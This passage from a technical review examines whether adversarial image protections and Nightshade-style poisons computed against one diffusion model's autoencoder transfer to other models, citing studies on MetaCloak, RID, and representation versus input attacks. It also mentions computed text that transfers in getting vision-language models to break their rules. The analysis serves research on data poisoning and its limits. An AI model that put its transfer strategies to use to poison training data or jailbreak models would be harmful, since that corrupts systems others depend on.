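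Liu and colleagues also tested a version of Anti-DreamBooth that uses several types of diffusion model as surrogates. It protected better than the single-surrogate version on one set of faces (0.80 against 0.88, where lower is better) and worse on another (0.84 against 0.76). The target was Stable Diffusion 2.1, so the comparison shows only that more surrogates don't always make a stronger perturbation.

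As evidence of transfer, Liu and colleagues show distorted pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, each fine-tuned on one person's protected photos. They also uploaded protected photos to Replicate, an online service that fine-tunes models. The face detection score fell from 98.9 to 21.8 percent with full fine-tuning, and by less with LoRA. They describe the service's data preparation as the unknown in this test. In 2023 the service was probably fine-tuning a version of Stable Diffusion with the same encoder that MetaCloak was computed on. MetaCloak also weakens quickly when clean photos are mixed in. The detection score was 0.07 with four protected photos and 0.79 when one of the four was clean.

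Guo, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting your portraits*, trained a network called RID that perturbs a face photo in 0.12 seconds on a graphics card. They trained one version to raise the average error of Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1. It still protected faces when the team fine-tuned Realistic Vision, which was not one of the three. But Realistic Vision is a community model built on Stable Diffusion 1.5, so this is an easy case of transfer. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained on particular models may struggle with unseen architectures.

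The five surrogates in MetaCloak and the three in RID therefore contain the same image encoder, as do the targets named in the two papers, so a poisoner should count different autoencoders rather than models. Park and colleagues found that five older protections made on Stable Diffusion 1.5 had no effect on SDXL, which is a reason to expect little from MetaCloak or RID there. MetaCloak might do somewhat better because it prepares for resizing, as did Park and colleagues' own generator, which worked better than the older protections.

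### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain more generally why some attacks transfer between models. They separate attacks on a model's input, such as changed pixels or words, from attacks on its representations, the numbers it computes internally. They argue that input attacks can transfer, but representation attacks do not unless the two models arrange their representations in nearly the same way.

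Their proof uses two networks that give the same output for every input but store the information differently. The first network turns an input x into a list of numbers φ(x) and outputs w · φ(x). The second stores Q⁻¹φ(x), where Q is an invertible matrix such as a rotation, and weights these numbers by Qᵀw. Q and Q⁻¹ cancel in the product, so the outputs are identical.

Suppose the first network represents a picture as (3, 1) and outputs the first number, 3. The second network stores the same two numbers in the opposite order, as (1, 3), and outputs the second one, which is also 3. If an attacker who can edit the first network's stored numbers subtracts 4 from the first number, the output drops to −1. The same subtraction in the second network gives (−3, 3), and the output is still 3. If the attacker instead finds a change to the picture that makes the first network store (−1, 1), the second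 network will store (1, −1), and both outputs drop to −1.

If Q is a random rotation, a representation attack is as likely to help the second network as to harm it. The effect on the second network is typically about √(2/(πH)) times the size of the original effect, where H is the number of values in the representation. This ratio is 8 percent for H = 100 and shrinks as H grows.

Gupta and colleagues then tested the idea on image classifiers. They trained ten copies of ResNet18, a standard network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten categories. The copies differed only in their random starting point, and each reached about 95 percent accuracy. The researchers took 20 pictures from one category and searched for a single perturbation that would make a classifier assign them all to another chosen category. They perturbed either the pixels or the numbers in one of four layers inside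 the network, using one to seven copies as surrogates.

Pixel perturbations worked about as well on the other copies as on the surrogates, or slightly worse. Perturbations inside the network worked on the surrogates but did much worse on the other copies. The first layer was a partial exception, perhaps because the copies had not yet diverged much there. Adding surrogates made no clear difference for either kind of perturbation, which is weak evidence against relying on extra surrogates. However, the smallest budget was 0.25, which looks very large next to the 16/255 (about 0.06) common for image poisons.

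Attacks on representations did transfer between closely related models. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama language model on three datasets, saved copies during training, and attacked them by adding computed numbers in front of the text. These attacks usually worked on the other copies, whose representations had a cosine similarity above 0.9. Between independently developed models, the similarity was below 0.05 and the attacks mostly failed.

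### Which kind is an encoder attack?

Gupta and colleagues did not study diffusion models or image poisons, so applying their distinction here is an inference. In an encoder attack, the attacker changes pixels, which every model receives, but chooses the change by its effect on one encoder's latent.

In many vision-language models, a vision network and a small adapter convert the picture before the language model receives it. Earlier studies had found that pictures altered to make one such model break its rules fail on others. Gupta and colleagues found, however, that text computed for the same purpose can transfer. They conclude that the altered pictures behave like attacks on representations, because each model's adapter converts pictures in its own way. A latent diffusion model has a similar layout, with the image encoder between the picture and the denoiser.

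The proof is more encouraging for an attacker. Suppose a second encoder stores exactly what the first one does in a different arrangement, so that E₂(x) = Q⁻¹E₁(x) for every picture. A poisoned dog photo x + d whose latent in the first encoder matches that of a cat picture y will also match it in the second:

E₂(x + d) = Q⁻¹E₁(x + d) ≈ Q⁻¹E₁(y) = E₂(y)

A targeted encoder attack can therefore still work on a second encoder that arranges its latent differently. It fails when that encoder responds differently to the altered pixels.

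There is some reason to expect a poison made against one autoencoder to fail on another. Classifiers trained on the same labels learn roughly the same function from pictures to categories. Autoencoders also learn a common function, which is to reproduce the picture they receive. A Nightshade poison depends on the encoder failing at this, since the photo shows a dog but its latent resembles a cat's. A second autoencoder that reproduces the altered photo accurately will encode a dog. Peng and colleagues' countermeasure fits this account, because training the autoencoder to reproduce protected photos undid most of the protection.

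A poison transfers if both autoencoders make the same mistake on it. Models that share encoder weights always do. Autoencoders with the same architecture and similar training images may share some mistakes, which would explain the partial transfer from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to SDXL. Shared mistakes would probably have to be common to explain Nightshade's success rates of 72 percent and more on mismatched models, and they can't explain its results on DeepFloyd, which has no encoder.

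The original encoder and SDXL's would make a good test because their latents have the same shape. A researcher could fit a linear map from the original encoder's latents to SDXL's on ordinary pictures, apply it to the original encoder's latents of poisoned pictures, and compare the results with SDXL's actual latents for those pictures. If they match, the two encoders respond to the poison in the same way. If SDXL's latents stay close to its latents for the clean versions, the poison exploited something specific to the original encoder.

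### Coarse, image-like changes

Transfer may also fail because each network handles the fine texture of most perturbations differently, so broader, smoother changes might transfer better. Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues tested this idea on classifiers in *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), using the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 as a tool.

Their attack encodes a photo as a latent, then adjusts the latent rather than the pixels until the decoded picture misleads a surrogate classifier. The decoder has learned to produce natural pictures, so small changes in the latent mostly become smooth changes in the pixels. A penalty discourages pixel changes beyond 16/255. The search runs for 150 steps. Each step randomly resizes and crops the decoded picture, and every ten steps the search smooths the change to the latent.

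On 1,000 ImageNet photos, with the convolutional network ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attack fooled four transformer-based classifiers an average of 86.5 percent of the time, compared with 72.8 percent for the best older method. On ViT-B/16, the hardest of the four to fool, the success rates were 71.3 and 49.5 percent. But on the four other convolutional networks, the best older method did slightly better, averaging 94 percent against 91. The smoother perturbation helped most when the target's design differed most from the surrogate's, which is the situation a poisoner faces with a new encoder.

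These results don't show how much the smoothness contributed, because the search also optimized for resizing and cropping. In MetaCloak, that kind of optimization made most of the difference by itself. The attack also had an easier goal than a poisoner has, because any wrong category counted as success, whereas a poisoned dog photo has to be encoded close to a cat photo.

An autoencoder may also be harder to mislead with smooth changes than a classifier is. A slight shift in shading can change a classifier's answer, but a good autoencoder reproduces the shading, and its latent for a slightly shaded dog still represents a dog. Smooth changes would then survive resizing and a new encoder but have less effect. This is a guess from how the two kinds of network work, though Kim and colleagues' results are consistent with it. BlurGuard's coarser patterns held up far better than PhotoGuard's when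 the pictures shrank, but had almost no advantage on FLUX.1.

Coarse patterns may be most useful for helping a poison survive the resizing and compression that scraped images go through. An attacker would still need the right encoder, or several candidates, to design a pattern that encodes as a cat.

### A published picture stays fixed

All of these strategies depend on models that exist when the attacker computes the perturbation. The picture may stay online for years, and a model that later trains on it may use an autoencoder built after the picture was posted.

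Tools meant to protect artists from style copying have the same problem. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested popular ones, some with millions of downloads. Simple steps such as enlarging a picture with ready-made software severely weakened the protections, and their user study found that copiers could easily get around all of them. They concluded that the tools give artists a false sense of security. An artist can't repair the protection afterwards, because the copier already has the picture and can wait for better software.

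Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, writing that "the defender has only one chance to protect the images". They removed many kinds of perturbation by giving ordinary image models a prompt as simple as "Denoise the image", and found that larger and more advanced models removed them better.

A poisoner has the same problem, and Nightshade poisons that fail to transfer also weaken the ones that work. Suppose an attacker posts 200 dog poisons computed on Stable Diffusion's encoder and later adds 50 computed on FLUX.2's. If the first 200 don't transfer, a model with FLUX.2's encoder trains on them as correctly captioned photos of dogs, which partly undoes the effect of the 50 working poisons.

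However, new models may reuse old autoencoders, as Wang and colleagues' argument about the small number of families implies. Reuse saves developers from training a new one, and many community models inherited Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. A poison that works on today's open autoencoders would then also work on many future models.

But the best-known model families have changed their autoencoders repeatedly. SDXL, FLUX.1 and FLUX.2 each introduced a new one, and newer research gives developers more reasons to change. In *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe REPA-E, a method that keeps updating the autoencoder while the denoiser trains, using a feature-matching loss like PixelDiT's to adjust both. They report that REPA-E made training 45 times faster than the standard method. If developers adopt it widely, each model could end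 up with its own encoder weights, even if several start from the same autoencoder. An old poison might still work if the weights change only a little, but somebody would have to test that.

Reuse of an open autoencoder is a safer assumption for RAPID than for a poisoner who targets a large company. A competitor with a limited budget who copies a service will probably fine-tune an existing open model and keep its autoencoder. The service can also retrain its decoder when a new autoencoder appears, which protects the pictures it produces from then on. Someone who posts poisoned photos for OpenAI or Google to scrape can't rely on the company using an open autoencoder.
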